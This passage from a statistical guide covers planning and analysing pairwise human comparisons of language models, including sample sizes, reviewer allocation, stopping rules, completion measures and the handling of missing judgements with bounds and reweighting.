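| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 87 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 49 |

These numbers exclude ties, which are most common when models are closely matched. Among the Arena comparisons that Lee examined, the median share of ties was 11% overall and 21% where the margin was 0.10 or less. With 21% ties, organisers would need to collect about 930 judgements to get 731 decisive ones.

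The formula requires an estimate of the margin before the study begins. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements, and the 56% in the example comes from a pilot of 50. The 95% confidence interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from about 42% to 70%. The true rate could be 70%, which would require only 66 judgements, or 50%, which would mean there is no difference to find. A pilot that small can distinguish a very large margin from a narrow one, but it is too imprecise to determine how many judgements to collect. It seems safer to choose the smallest margin that would affect a decision, such as which model to release, and to plan for enough judgements to detect it.

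### How close real comparisons are

Lee applied the formula to votes from Arena and to MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. From Arena, Lee included only the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements. Their median margin was 0.32, a win rate of 82%, which 26 judgements are enough to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median margin in this group was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgements to detect.

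The 17.6% figure comes from six of 34 match-ups, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. Lee's figures for the closest contests are also rough. The margin at the 10th percentile is 0.082 in the main results and 0.133 in an appendix, and Lee's interval for it runs from 0.057 to 0.186. Across that interval, the number of judgements needed falls from about 810 to 76.

Close contests were also common in two other datasets. Margins were 0.10 or less in 14% of 5,016 comparisons of machine-generated images and in 27 of 66 match-ups between models that write code. But these analyses included any contest with at least ten decisive judgements, and ten is too few to estimate a margin reliably. A model with a true win rate of 70% would win between four and six of ten judgements about a third of the time, making the contest look close.

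If one model's true win rate is 56%, a study with 100 judgements has only about a 22% chance of detecting the difference. About 78% of such studies would find no significant difference, and it would be a mistake to report that the models were equally good. Lee recommends calling these studies underpowered instead.

Showing that two models are nearly equal requires a narrow confidence interval around a 50% win rate. If 100 judgements split evenly, the interval still runs from 40% to 60%. Ruling out win rates below 45% or above 55% takes about 385 judgements, and even then the split must be almost exactly even.

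### Choosing prompts that reveal more

Some prompts show a difference between models more clearly than others, and concentrating on them might reduce the number of judgements needed. The information in a judgement is roughly proportional to the square of the margin between the models on that kind of prompt. Lee proved that if every kind of prompt is about equally informative, no allocation of judgements does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is.

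Concentrating judgements on a few kinds of prompt helps when those kinds account for most of the difference between models. Lee tested a two-stage method that collects a few judgements on every kind of prompt, then assigns the rest to the kinds with the largest apparent margins. On replayed Arena votes, the method did not improve the average chance of detecting a difference and sometimes lowered it, because the first stage used up judgements and often picked the wrong kinds of prompt. On MT-Bench, the average chance of detection across 15 match-ups rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain coming from a few match-ups.

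The two-stage method also changes what is measured, because its final test shows which model wins on the selected prompts. If X is much better at code and Y is slightly better at everything else, the models could tie overall while X wins the test. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by weighting the verdicts. A verdict on a prompt picked twice as often as it would normally occur gets half the weight, so the result still applies to the original mix of prompts.

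In their method, a language model predicts which response people will prefer on each prompt, and people supply the actual verdicts. Poor predictions slow the method down but do not raise the risk of naming the wrong winner. The researchers ranked sets of models with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget, although part of that saving came from choosing which models to compare. Their theory, like Lee's, implies that prompt selection works only when preferences vary from prompt to prompt and the software can predict that variation.

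Organisers can also write prompts designed to separate models. Lee found that, for match-ups in both datasets, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee argues that curated prompts therefore produce larger margins, but the evidence for this is mixed, since the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321). A result on curated prompts also applies only to similar tasks.

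### More pairs or more reviewers per pair

The budget formula assumes independent judgements, but three verdicts on the same pair of responses are not independent. If one response contains an obvious mistake, all three reviewers will probably reject it, and the second and third verdicts add little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

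$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of judgements per pair, and $\rho$ is the within-pair correlation. $\rho$ is 0 if verdicts on the same pair are no more alike than verdicts on different pairs, and 1 if reviewers always agree. When verdicts are coded by which model the reviewer preferred, $\rho$ nearly equals Krippendorff's alpha, so a study that measures agreement already has an estimate of it.

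With 200 pairs, three reviewers each and a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the 600 judgements carry as much information about the win rate as 333 independent ones. The table shows other ways to allocate the same 600 judgements.

| Pairs | Reviewers per pair | Equivalent independent judgements | Smallest win rate detectable with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 56.6% |
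| 300 | 2 | 429 | 57.8% |
| 200 | 3 | 333 | 58.9% |
| 120 | 5 | 231 | 60.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 130 | 64.2% |

The benefit of adding reviewers to a fixed set of pairs is also limited. At this correlation, 200 pairs can never provide more information than 500 independent judgements, however many people judge them.

The best way to estimate a win rate, then, is to use as many pairs as possible with one reviewer each. Two studies of other rating tasks support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once consistently produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets for collecting labels. In all 15, spreading the labels across items did better than concentrating them, and the difference was significant in 14.

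Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They simulated two models whose answers could be checked against people's labels. Model A answered as people do, while model B's answers had some random noise added. They varied the number of items, $N$, and the number of responses per item, $K$, to see which combinations could tell the models apart. They conclude that increasing $K$ is often the better use of a budget, and that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten responses per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had earlier reported benefits from as many as 100 responses per item.

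The best number of responses per item, $K$, depended on what the researchers measured. When they counted how often each model matched the majority label, one or very few responses per item usually worked best. A high $K$ helped when they compared the whole spread of answers, for example whether a model reproduced a 60–40 split among people. For a dataset of possibly toxic comments, they needed 2,500 responses at one per comment for the majority measure, and 1,000 responses at 120 per comment for a measure of the spread.

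The second of those designs covers only about eight comments. That can work in a simulation where the noise affects every comment, but real models may do well on some prompts and badly on others, and eight prompts would not show that variation. The researchers did not test their recommendations on newly collected data. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the advice as collecting more items to measure the majority verdict and using more raters to measure the range of opinion. A win rate is an average over pairs, so the advice to collect more items applies to it.

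Using more than one reviewer on some pairs can still help when expert-written prompts are scarce, because a second verdict on an existing pair is better than none. The organisers also need an overlap set to measure agreement, and this need not reduce precision much. If 100 of 500 pairs get two reviewers and the rest get one, the 600 judgements give about the same precision as 530 independent ones, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same pair.

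Judgements by the same person can also be correlated. Suppose five reviewers each judge 120 different pairs, and some lean towards X's style. A correlation of just 0.02 between verdicts from the same reviewer would make the 600 judgements equivalent to about 180 independent ones. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using toxicity ratings in which the same people rated every comment in a batch of 20. When their simulation kept each batch's raters together instead of treating every rating as separate, the budget needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings on four of eight measures, and at least doubled on the others. Spreading the work over more reviewers reduces the problem.

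### Careless verdicts and shared biases

Suppose all reviewers would give the same verdict on any given pair if they paid full attention, but each independently gives the opposite verdict with probability 0.2. Two reviewers then agree when neither makes this mistake or both do, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The slips also pull the win rate towards one half. If X's output is better in 60% of pairs, X will win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of judgements. Its margin over one half shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, and the number of judgements needed rises about 2.8-fold, from 263 to 731. In general, the number rises by a factor of 1 / kappa, where kappa is calculated from verdicts coded by position. Here kappa is 0.36, and 1 / 0.36 is about 2.8.

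| Chance of a slip | Two reviewers agree | Increase in judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6-fold |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8-fold |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3-fold |

This calculation applies only to careless or random disagreement. If 56% of people sincerely prefer X's responses, the true preference rate is 56%, not 60%. Organisers also should not apply the increase to a margin from a pilot with similar reviewers, because the slips have already reduced that margin.

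More judgements can compensate for reviewers' independent errors, but not for a bias they share. For example, if two models are equally useful but one writes longer answers, reviewers who prefer length might give that model 56% of the votes. With 100 judgements, the organisers would probably find no significant difference. With 10,000, the confidence interval would run from 55% to 57%, and they would confidently but wrongly conclude that the model with longer answers was more useful. They have to address such a bias in the design of the comparison, for instance by changing the instructions or matching the lengths of the responses.

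Lee calculates that if a shared influence gave all the judgements in a study a correlation of only 0.001 with one another, they could never provide more information than 1,000 independent judgements. Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power requires 1,051 independent judgements, so no number of reviewers would be enough. Lee found almost no correlation from repeated prompts on Arena, where nearly every prompt appears once per match-up, but that check could not detect a taste shared by all visitors.

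### Three measures of completion

Reviewers drop out, deadlines pass and money runs out, so many studies end with fewer judgements than planned. Three measures describe how much of the review took place:

- **Judgement completion** is the number of judgements collected divided by the number planned.
- **Pair coverage** is the share of planned pairs with at least one valid judgement.
- **Full-review rate** is the share of planned pairs that received every planned judgement.

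In the invented study of models X and Y, judgement completion was 56% (10 of 18), pair coverage was 83% (5 of 6 pairs) and the full-review rate was 17% (1 of 6).

Any of these figures alone can mislead. Suppose organisers plan 900 judgements, three on each of 300 pairs, and collect 630. Judgement completion is 70% however the 630 are distributed, but the other measures can vary widely with the distribution. The last column of the table again uses a within-pair correlation of 0.4, at which the full 900 judgements would give as much information as 500 independent ones.

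| Distribution of the 630 judgements | Pair coverage | Full-review rate | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 pairs with three, 90 with none | 70% | 70% | 350 |
| 165 pairs with three, 135 with one | 100% | 55% | 387 |
| 30 pairs with three, 270 with two | 100% | 10% | 432 |

The study with the lowest full-review rate, 10%, gives the most precise win rate. It also includes every prompt, whereas the study that finished 210 pairs has no information about the other 90. If those 90 pairs had the longest or most technical prompts, that study's result may not hold for them.

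Even deciding each pair by majority vote loses little in the last case, because a third reviewer cannot overturn two who already agree. If reviewers agree 68% of the time, about 184 of the 270 pairs with two judgements are already decided. Adding the 30 complete pairs gives 214, slightly more than the 210 in the study that finished each pair before starting the next. Organisers who fear running out of time should therefore get one judgement on every pair before collecting any second judgements.

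Organisers should also measure completion against the original plan. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), which apply to federal surveys, advise agencies to calculate response rates without substitutions. Otherwise a survey could reach a high rate by replacing everyone who refused. Similarly, organisers who swap 50 difficult, unreviewed pairs for 50 easy ones have not raised their pair coverage.

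### Why the stopping rule comes first

Suppose the organisers planned 900 judgements, but check the results at 630, see that X is significantly ahead, and decide that 70% completion is enough. They would have carried on if X had not been ahead. Each check then adds another chance of declaring a winner when there is no real difference. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites calculations by Armitage and colleagues from 1969 for tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate. Stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks at the data, and to 37.4% with 100 looks.

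This problem does not arise if a review ends early for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a fixed deadline. But readers can't tell afterwards whether the organisers would have stopped at 70% whatever the result. The organisers can remove this doubt by recording in advance the number of judgements, the completion rate they will accept on each measure, and when they will look at the results.

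Evaluators can still plan to look at the results early if they demand stronger evidence each time. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that a 1.07% threshold at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The Pocock correction also uses the same threshold at every look, 2.21% for three looks. The O'Brien–Fleming correction sets a very strict threshold early on and leaves the final one almost unchanged.

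Checking results early can reduce the average number of judgements needed. With one look halfway and the Pocock correction, a comparison that would otherwise need 731 judgements needs up to 804. But if the true win rate is 56%, the study has a 59% chance of stopping halfway, and the average falls to about 567. Organisers who cannot fix the timing of their looks can use an alpha-spending function, a rule for how much of the 5% false-positive risk they may use by each stage. This also allows for a review that ends with more or fewer judgements than planned, as long as the results so far do not influence when they look.

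A confidence sequence lets the organisers check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it can fail when evaluators keep checking and stop once the interval looks good. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every judgement, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true win rate, however long the study runs.

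The intervals have to be wider in return. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, kept them to less than twice the usual width over a very wide range of sample sizes. After 731 judgements, an ordinary interval extends about 3.6 percentage points on either side of the win rate. Their simplest formula gives about 7.6 points, and they recommend more elaborate formulas that give narrower intervals.

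Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a related method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets on X at every judgement. If the gambler expects X to win 56% of the time, each verdict for X multiplies the gambler's money by 1.12 and each verdict for Y multiplies it by 0.88. A second gambler bets on Y in the same way. If the models are equal, the chance that either gambler ever reaches 40 units is at most 5%, so the organisers can check after every verdict and stop when one of them reaches 40. If X's true win rate is 56%, this takes roughly 510 judgements on average, compared with 731 for a fixed design. However, some studies would need more than 1,000, and a gambler who expected the wrong win rate would take longer.

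### Where the 80% conventions come from

A familiar minimum for completed review is 80%. US official surveys use that figure only to decide when to analyse nonresponse bias. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to plan an analysis if they expect fewer than 80% of the sampled people or organisations to respond, and to carry one out if the actual rate is below 80%. For individual questions, the threshold is 70%. FCSM's *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee*, a page from the federal committee on statistical methods, describes the 80% rule as a requirement for all federal surveys.

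Falling below 80% thus obliges an agency to investigate, but does not make the survey invalid. The agency has to examine how those who responded differ from those who did not, and whether the data are missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps have nothing to do with the answers. The guidelines give a formula for the resulting bias in an average:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_{\text{missing}}}{n}\,\bigl(\bar y_{\text{observed}} - \bar y_{\text{missing}}\bigr)$$

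The bias from incomplete review is the share of pairs left unjudged multiplied by the difference in win rate between judged and unjudged pairs, so a coverage threshold alone can't determine how large the bias is. If X wins 56% of the 80% of pairs that reviewers judged but would have won 46% of the rest, the bias is 0.2 × 10, or two percentage points. If X would also have won 56% of the rest, there is no bias, whether coverage is 80% or 40%.

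The exact threshold is a convention. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* sets its trigger at a response rate of 85% and applies it to every stage of data collection before any data are released. Clinical researchers use a similar rule of thumb for tr ​ial dropout, in which losing fewer than 5% of patients is unlikely to matter much and losing more than 20% casts serious doubt on the result. Like the 85% trigger, this rule is a prompt to look more closely, because a trial that loses few patients can still be biased if those who left were the ones the treatment harmed.

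In a comparison of models, a 20% shortfall in judgements reduces precision only slightly if the missing ones are a random selection. If reviewers complete 585 of 731 planned judgements, the confidence interval is about 12% wider and power falls from 90% to about 83%. The greater risk is that the judgements are not missing at random.

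## What missing judgements do to a result

Organisers can easily calculate how much precision they lose when a review is unfinished, but have more difficulty telling whether the missing judgements would have resembled the ones they have.

### How judgements go missing

Some pairs go unjudged because time or money runs out. The harm then depends on the order in which the pairs were reviewed. If the organisers sorted the prompts by topic or length, the unjudged pairs will all be of one kind. Other pairs receive too few judgements to decide them, for example when a protocol requires four votes out of five and only three reviewers answer.

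Reviewers also skip pairs or answer "cannot tell". As de Raadt notes in *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, a person may decline to rate something because no category fits or a category is unclear. These gaps are more worrying than those caused by a missed deadline, because something about the pair caused them. Reviewers who quit partway leave all their remaining pairs unjudged, and their tastes may differ from those of the reviewers who stay.

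Organisers also remove some judgements after collecting them. They exclude reviewers who fail quality checks, and they discard every tie if they calculate the win rate from decisive verdicts only. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) describes a worse case in another paper, on a method for choosing a language model's next word. Participants had scored the method against two alternatives, but that paper left out the scores for one alternative, a third of all the scores collected, without disclosing it. Organisers who still have the discarded verdicts can restore them and recalculate the result without guessing what they contained.

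*Measuring agreement among several raters* distinguishes ratings that were planned and then lost from ratings that nobody planned to collect. Both leave empty cells in the table of ratings, but only the first kind are missing judgements. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, called for one primary rating of each of 600 pairs and a second rating of a 20% sample. Reviewers supplied 599 of the 600 primary ratings, so the study was almost complete even though most pairs had only one rating.

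### Random and non-random gaps

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin set out when researchers can safely ignore why data are missing, and introduced the condition "missing at random". A three-part classification of missing data later became standard through a textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin.

Judgements are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the pair, the reviewer or the verdict. This happens when, for example, a server fault wipes out a random tenth of the verdicts or a deadline cuts off a randomly ordered queue. The remaining judgements are then a smaller random sample of the planned ones.

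Judgements are missing at random if whether they are missing depends only on things the organisers recorded. Suppose reviewers often skip long prompts, but among prompts of the same length, skipping does not depend on which response they would have preferred. The plain win rate is then biased towards the short prompts, but the organisers can correct it because they know every prompt's length.

Judgements are missing not at random if their absence depends on what the verdicts would have been, even after accounting for everything on record. Suppose model B's wins are obvious, while model A tends to win on a technical detail that takes ten minutes to check. Hurried reviewers will skip many of the pairs that A would have won, and the organisers cannot detect this from their records.

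The term "missing at random" is misleading because it covers gaps that follow an obvious pattern. Researchers also use it in two senses. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin's definition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, but most later authors require the condition to hold for any gaps the same process could have produced. Several of these later authors cite Rubin for the stricter version. Readers therefore learn more from a description of how the gaps arose than from the label.

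Organisers can check for the first kind of gap by comparing completion rates across prompt lengths, topics and reviewers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did this for model judges that scored an AI dental coach. Missing scores clustered in particular judges and questions and, for one model, in longer prompts. The local judges produced the same gaps when rerun on the same items, which rules out a temporary fault. The paper therefore limits its results to the responses that every judge could score.

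No check of the recorded verdicts can establish whether the others are missing at random, because that depends on the verdicts nobody has seen. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, call the missing-at-random assumption untestable for this reason. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and that researchers adopt it because it lets them report a single number.

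### What 210 of 300 pairs can show

Suppose organisers plan to compare models A and B on 300 pairs, with one reviewer per pair and no ties. The review stops after 210 pairs, and B has won 126 of them (60%).

If the other 90 verdicts are missing completely at random, the 95% confidence interval for B's win rate on prompts of this kind in general is about 53% to 67%. For the 300 planned pairs alone, the interval is narrower, about 56% to 64%, because the organisers already know 210 of the verdicts.

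Without any assumption about the gaps, the organisers can still work out the two extremes. If B would have lost all 90 unseen pairs, it has 126 wins out of 300, or 42%. If B would have won all 90, it has 216, or 72%. These are called worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski has developed them since 1989 into a general method. If reviewers covered a share $c$ of the pairs and B won a share $w$ of those, then

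$$w\,c \;\le\; \text{B's true share} \;\le\; w\,c + (1 - c)$$

The distance between the bounds is the share of pairs missing, $1-c$, which is 30 percentage points here. When each pair has several reviewers and every pair counts equally, the distance is the share of planned judgements missing. For scores from 1 to 5, a formula in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the distance four times the missing share, so if 30% of the scores are missing, the bounds on the average score are 1.2 points apart.

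A larger study does not narrow these bounds. With 2,100 of 3,000 pairs reviewed and the same 60% win rate, the confidence interval shrinks to 58–62%, but the bounds remain at 42% and 72%. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which more data reduces, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce.

B has 126 wins and needs 150 for half of the 300 pairs, so it falls behind only if it would have won fewer than 24 of the 90 unjudged pairs, or about 27%. Organisers can ask whether a drop from 60% to 27% is plausible, given what they know about the missing pairs. They can also consider how reviewers would have had to behave to hide a tie. If each model would have won 150 pairs, reviewers judged 84% of B's wins (126 of 150) but only 56% of A's (84 of 150). A deadline is unlikely to cause such a difference if the queue is in random order, but reviewers choosing which pairs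 to skip might.

The lower bound also gives a general rule. B's lead on the planned pairs is safe without assumptions only if it would survive losing every unseen pair:

$$w\,c > \tfrac12 \quad\text{so}\quad c > \frac{1}{2w}$$

| B's win rate on reviewed pairs | Coverage must exceed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 96% |
| 55% | 91% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 56% |

At a 60% win rate, the organisers would have needed reviews of more than 250 of the 300 pairs. Coverage of half or less can never satisfy the rule, even if B wins every reviewed pair. The conventional 80% coverage guarantees that missing judgements can't erase a lead only if the win rate is above 62.5%, so it is too low for close contests and higher than necessary for lopsided ones.

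The rule covers only the planned pairs. A claim about similar prompts in general must also account for chance in which 300 prompts the organisers drew. B would then need about 167 wins out of 300 to secure its lead. At a 60% win rate, that means reviewing 93% of the pairs.

### Between the best guess and the worst case

Many statisticians consider worst-case bounds too pessimistic to be useful. William Cochran discussed them for surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were so wide. Jiang and Ding object that the extremes are unrealistic, since B would have to win or lose every missing pair. Manski replies that wide bounds accurately describe what the data show, and that a narrower answer is only as believable as the assumption behind it.

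For comparisons of models, the disagreement matters mostly when coverage is moderate. The one missing primary rating in *PresenceBench* could change a win rate over all 600 pairs by at most 0.17 percentage points, so no assumption about it is needed. At 70% coverage, some assumption is unavoidable, but it can be much weaker than assuming that judgements are missing at random. If the organisers are confident that B would have won between 40% and 70% of the unjudged pairs, its overall share is between 54% and 63%, and B still leads. Readers who find that 40–70% range too narrow can substitute their own.

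Jiang and Ding narrow the bounds by using the reasons why data are missing. In their example, a survey of HIV in rural Malawi, some people had refused a test or were in hospital, which could well be related to their HIV status. Others had moved away or were missing because of careless data collection, which was probably unrelated. Treating only the second kind of gap as random cut the width of the bounds by more than half.

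Suppose 60 of the 90 missing pairs were still in the queue when the review stopped, and reviewers had skipped the other 30. If the queue was in random order, the absence of the 60 is unrelated to how either model performed, so they can be set aside, which leaves 240 pairs. B's share is then between 52.5% (126 of 240) and 65% (156 of 240). B keeps its lead even if it would have lost every skipped pair. This calculation only requires the organisers to have logged why each judgement is missing. If they are unsure about a reason, they can calculate the bounds both ways, as Jiang and Ding suggest.

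### Reweighting the reviewed pairs

Now suppose the organisers look at the length of the prompts and find the following.

| | Planned | Reviewed | Won by B | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 200 | 180 | 117 | 65% |
| Long prompts | 100 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All | 300 | 210 | 126 | 60% |

The queue cannot have been in random order. A random 60 pairs would have included about 40 short prompts, but only 20 are missing. The bounds of 52.5% and 65% therefore no longer hold, and the organisers have to go back to 42% and 72% or find another assumption.

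The table also shows why 60% is misleading. Long prompts make up a third of the planned pairs but only a seventh of the reviewed ones, and B does badly on them. If the missing judgements are random among prompts of the same length, B would have won about 130 of the 200 short prompts and 30 of the 100 long ones, or 160 of 300 (53%).

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer and extends to more complicated cases. Each reviewed pair gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being reviewed. Reviewers judged 90% of the short prompts, so each of those verdicts counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 pairs. They judged 30% of the long prompts, so each of those counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33 pairs. B's weighted wins are 117 × 1.11 + 9 × 3.33 = 160, out of a total weight of 300. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* describes this as rebalancing the complete cases so that they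 represent the whole sample. It contrasts the method with multiple imputation, in which researchers fill each gap with values drawn from a statistical model, repeat this several times and combine the results.

Weighting reduces precision, because the 30 long prompts have to represent 100. The 210 weighted verdicts carry about as much information as 162 equally weighted ones. The confidence interval is now about 46% to 61%, so the organisers can no longer say which model people prefer overall.

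The organisers can still conclude that B leads on the short prompts. B won 117 of the 200 planned comparisons, so its share is at least 58.5% however the 20 missing judgements would have gone. The lead also holds after allowing for chance in which short prompts the organisers drew. On the long prompts, B's share could be anywhere from 9% to 79%.

The same correction applies when organisers deliberately review some kinds of pair more than others. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to decide whether AI-written research forecasts matched later papers. It found a match in about 1.7% of 51,770 forecast–paper pairs. An expert then checked 80 pairs, half of which the judge had called matches, and accepted 42 (53%) as matches. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all pairs would put the overall match rate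 between 13% and 21%.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting corrects only for what the organisers recorded. If reviewers skipped the long prompts where A's answer was better but hard to verify, the 30 they judged do not represent the 70 they skipped, and weighting increases the error.

Weighting also needs every kind of pair to have a real chance of review, a condition statisticians call positivity. If reviewers had judged no long prompts, there would be no verdicts to weight. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* notes that without positivity the variance may grow without limit and the data may not determine the answer. A very small chance is nearly as bad. If reviewers had judged three of the 100 long prompts, each verdict would count as about 33 pairs, and changing one would move B's overall win rate by about 11 percentage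 points.

In a hospital study, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, doctors had ordered certain blood tests for only some of the patients they tested for respiratory viruses. The researchers used weighting to estimate what share of all the patients would have had a positive result. For one marker of heart damage, weighting raised the estimate from 8.01% to 11.06%. But the largest weight was almost 36, and capping the extreme weights lowered the estimate to 8.61%, so most of the increase came from a few heavily weighted patients.

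The chance of review is also usually an estimate. When it depends only on which of two lengths a prompt has, organisers can calculate it from counts, but when it depends on length, topic, language and reviewer, they need a statistical model, which may be wrong. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated a case in which this model was slightly wrong and found that weighted estimates were sensitive to the error when some of the estimated chances were small. Doubly robust methods add a second model to predict the missing values and need only one of the two models to be right, but they were also sensitive in this simulation, where both models were slightly wrong.

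For a study of a few hundred pairs, it seems wiser to weight by one or two features that clearly affected whether reviews were completed, and to report the unweighted result and the largest weight as well.

### Agreement on an incomplete overlap set

Missing judgements distort agreement more than they distort the win rate, because a pair enters the overlap set only if two reviewers judged it. Suppose a second reviewer goes through the same 300 pairs and also judges 90% of the short prompts and 30% of the long ones. If the two reviewers' gaps are unrelated, both will have judged about 162 pairs with short prompts (81%) and 9 with long ones (9%). Long prompts are a third of the planned pairs but only 5% of the overlap set.

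If the reviewers agree on 80% of short prompts and 60% of long ones, raw agreement in the overlap set is 79%. If both had judged every pair, raw agreement would have been 73%, and kappa, with verdicts coded by position, would have been 0.47 instead of 0.58. The reviewers look more consistent than they are because they left out pairs on which they would have disagreed more often. Weighting could correct this in principle, but the estimate for long prompts would be based on nine pairs. Without assumptions about the missing judgements, agreement on all 300 pairs could be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

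Organisers should not treat an empty cell as one more category, since two reviewers who both skipped a pair would then count as agreeing. In simulations, *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (2019) found that a kappa calculated this way was heavily biased. It recommends dropping any item that lacks a rating when ratings are missing completely at random or not at random. That advice does not cover gaps that depend on a recorded feature, like prompt length in this example. More flexible methods can use data in which each reviewer rated only some items, but according to *Estimating Interrater Reliability from Incomplete Data*, they all assume that the unobserved ratings are missing at random.

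Italy's national research evaluation agency ran two experiments to test whether citation-based scores agreed with peer review on random samples of journal articles. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, explain that the first experiment was part of a national assessment, which could not finish until every article had a review. The second began after the assessment was over, and some reviewers refused to take part. The agency ignored the missing reviews when it calculated agreement. Baccini and colleagues recalculated kappa with a method that follows the sampling design, and developed tests of whether the share of missing reviews differed between fields. They found at most weak agreement in every area of science and engineering, although the agency had presented the results as support for using both kinds of score.

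A very small overlap set makes reviewer agreement hard to estimate. In a later study by Li and colleagues, eight people labelled 340 forecast–paper pairs, but only 30 pairs had labels from two or more people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.135. With about three labels on each of the 30 pairs, chance alone could shift that value by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the reviewers may have agreed no more than chance would predict, or may have reached "fair" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The kappa value also covers only 9% of the labelled pairs. *PresenceBench* avoided this problem by stratifying its 20% overlap sample.

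### Designs that survive an interruption

The easiest way to guard against bias from an unfinished review is to put the pairs in random order before it begins. If a deadline ends the review early, the unreached pairs are missing completely at random, and the ordinary confidence interval is valid. Random order does not prevent bias from pairs that reviewers choose to skip.

With two reviewers, the organisers also have to decide whether both follow the same order. Suppose each finishes 210 of the 300 pairs.

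| Order of review | Pairs with at least one judgement | Pairs with two judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the same random order | 210 | 210 |
| Each follows a separate random order | 273 | 147 |
| The second reviewer follows the first one's order in reverse | 300 | 120 |

Reversing the order looks like the best choice for most studies, because every pair gets a judgement and the 120 pairs in the middle of the list are a random overlap set.

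Random order can still produce an uneven mix if the review stops very early. The first 30 pairs might include 15 to 25 short prompts instead of the planned 20. Organisers can prevent this by releasing the pairs in balanced blocks. In the example, each of ten blocks would have 20 short prompts and ten long ones, and reviewers must finish one block before the next opens. If the review stopped after seven blocks, they would have judged 140 short prompts and 70 long ones. At win rates of 65% and 30%, B would have won 112 of the 210, or 53%, with no need for weighting. Blocks also stop reviewers from judging all the easy pairs first, and if reviewers skip the long prompts in the first block, the organisers find out in time to respond.

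When a review has ended with suspicious gaps, the best remedy is a follow-up sample. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described doing this for postal surveys by sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who did not reply. The organisers could choose 45 of the 90 unseen pairs at random and make sure someone judges every one, with more time or better pay if necessary. If B wins 18 of the 45, or 40%, its overall share is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Adding the new verdicts to the old would give 144 out of 255, or 56%, which is too high because each follow-up pair represents two unseen pairs and should count twice.

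The confidence interval for the 300 planned pairs is now about 51% to 57%, so B's lead on them is established. For similar prompts in general, the interval is 48% to 60%. Choosing the 45 pairs at random matters more here than the extra coverage. If the organisers had let reviewers pick which 45 to judge and got the same verdicts, the worst-case bounds would be 48% and 63%, and the lead would still be in doubt.

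The follow-up has to be nearly complete. If five of the 45 pairs again went unjudged, they would leave 3.3 percentage points of uncertainty, enough to put this lead back in doubt. New reviewers may also have different tastes, so it is sensible to include some already judged pairs and check whether the new verdicts match the old ones.

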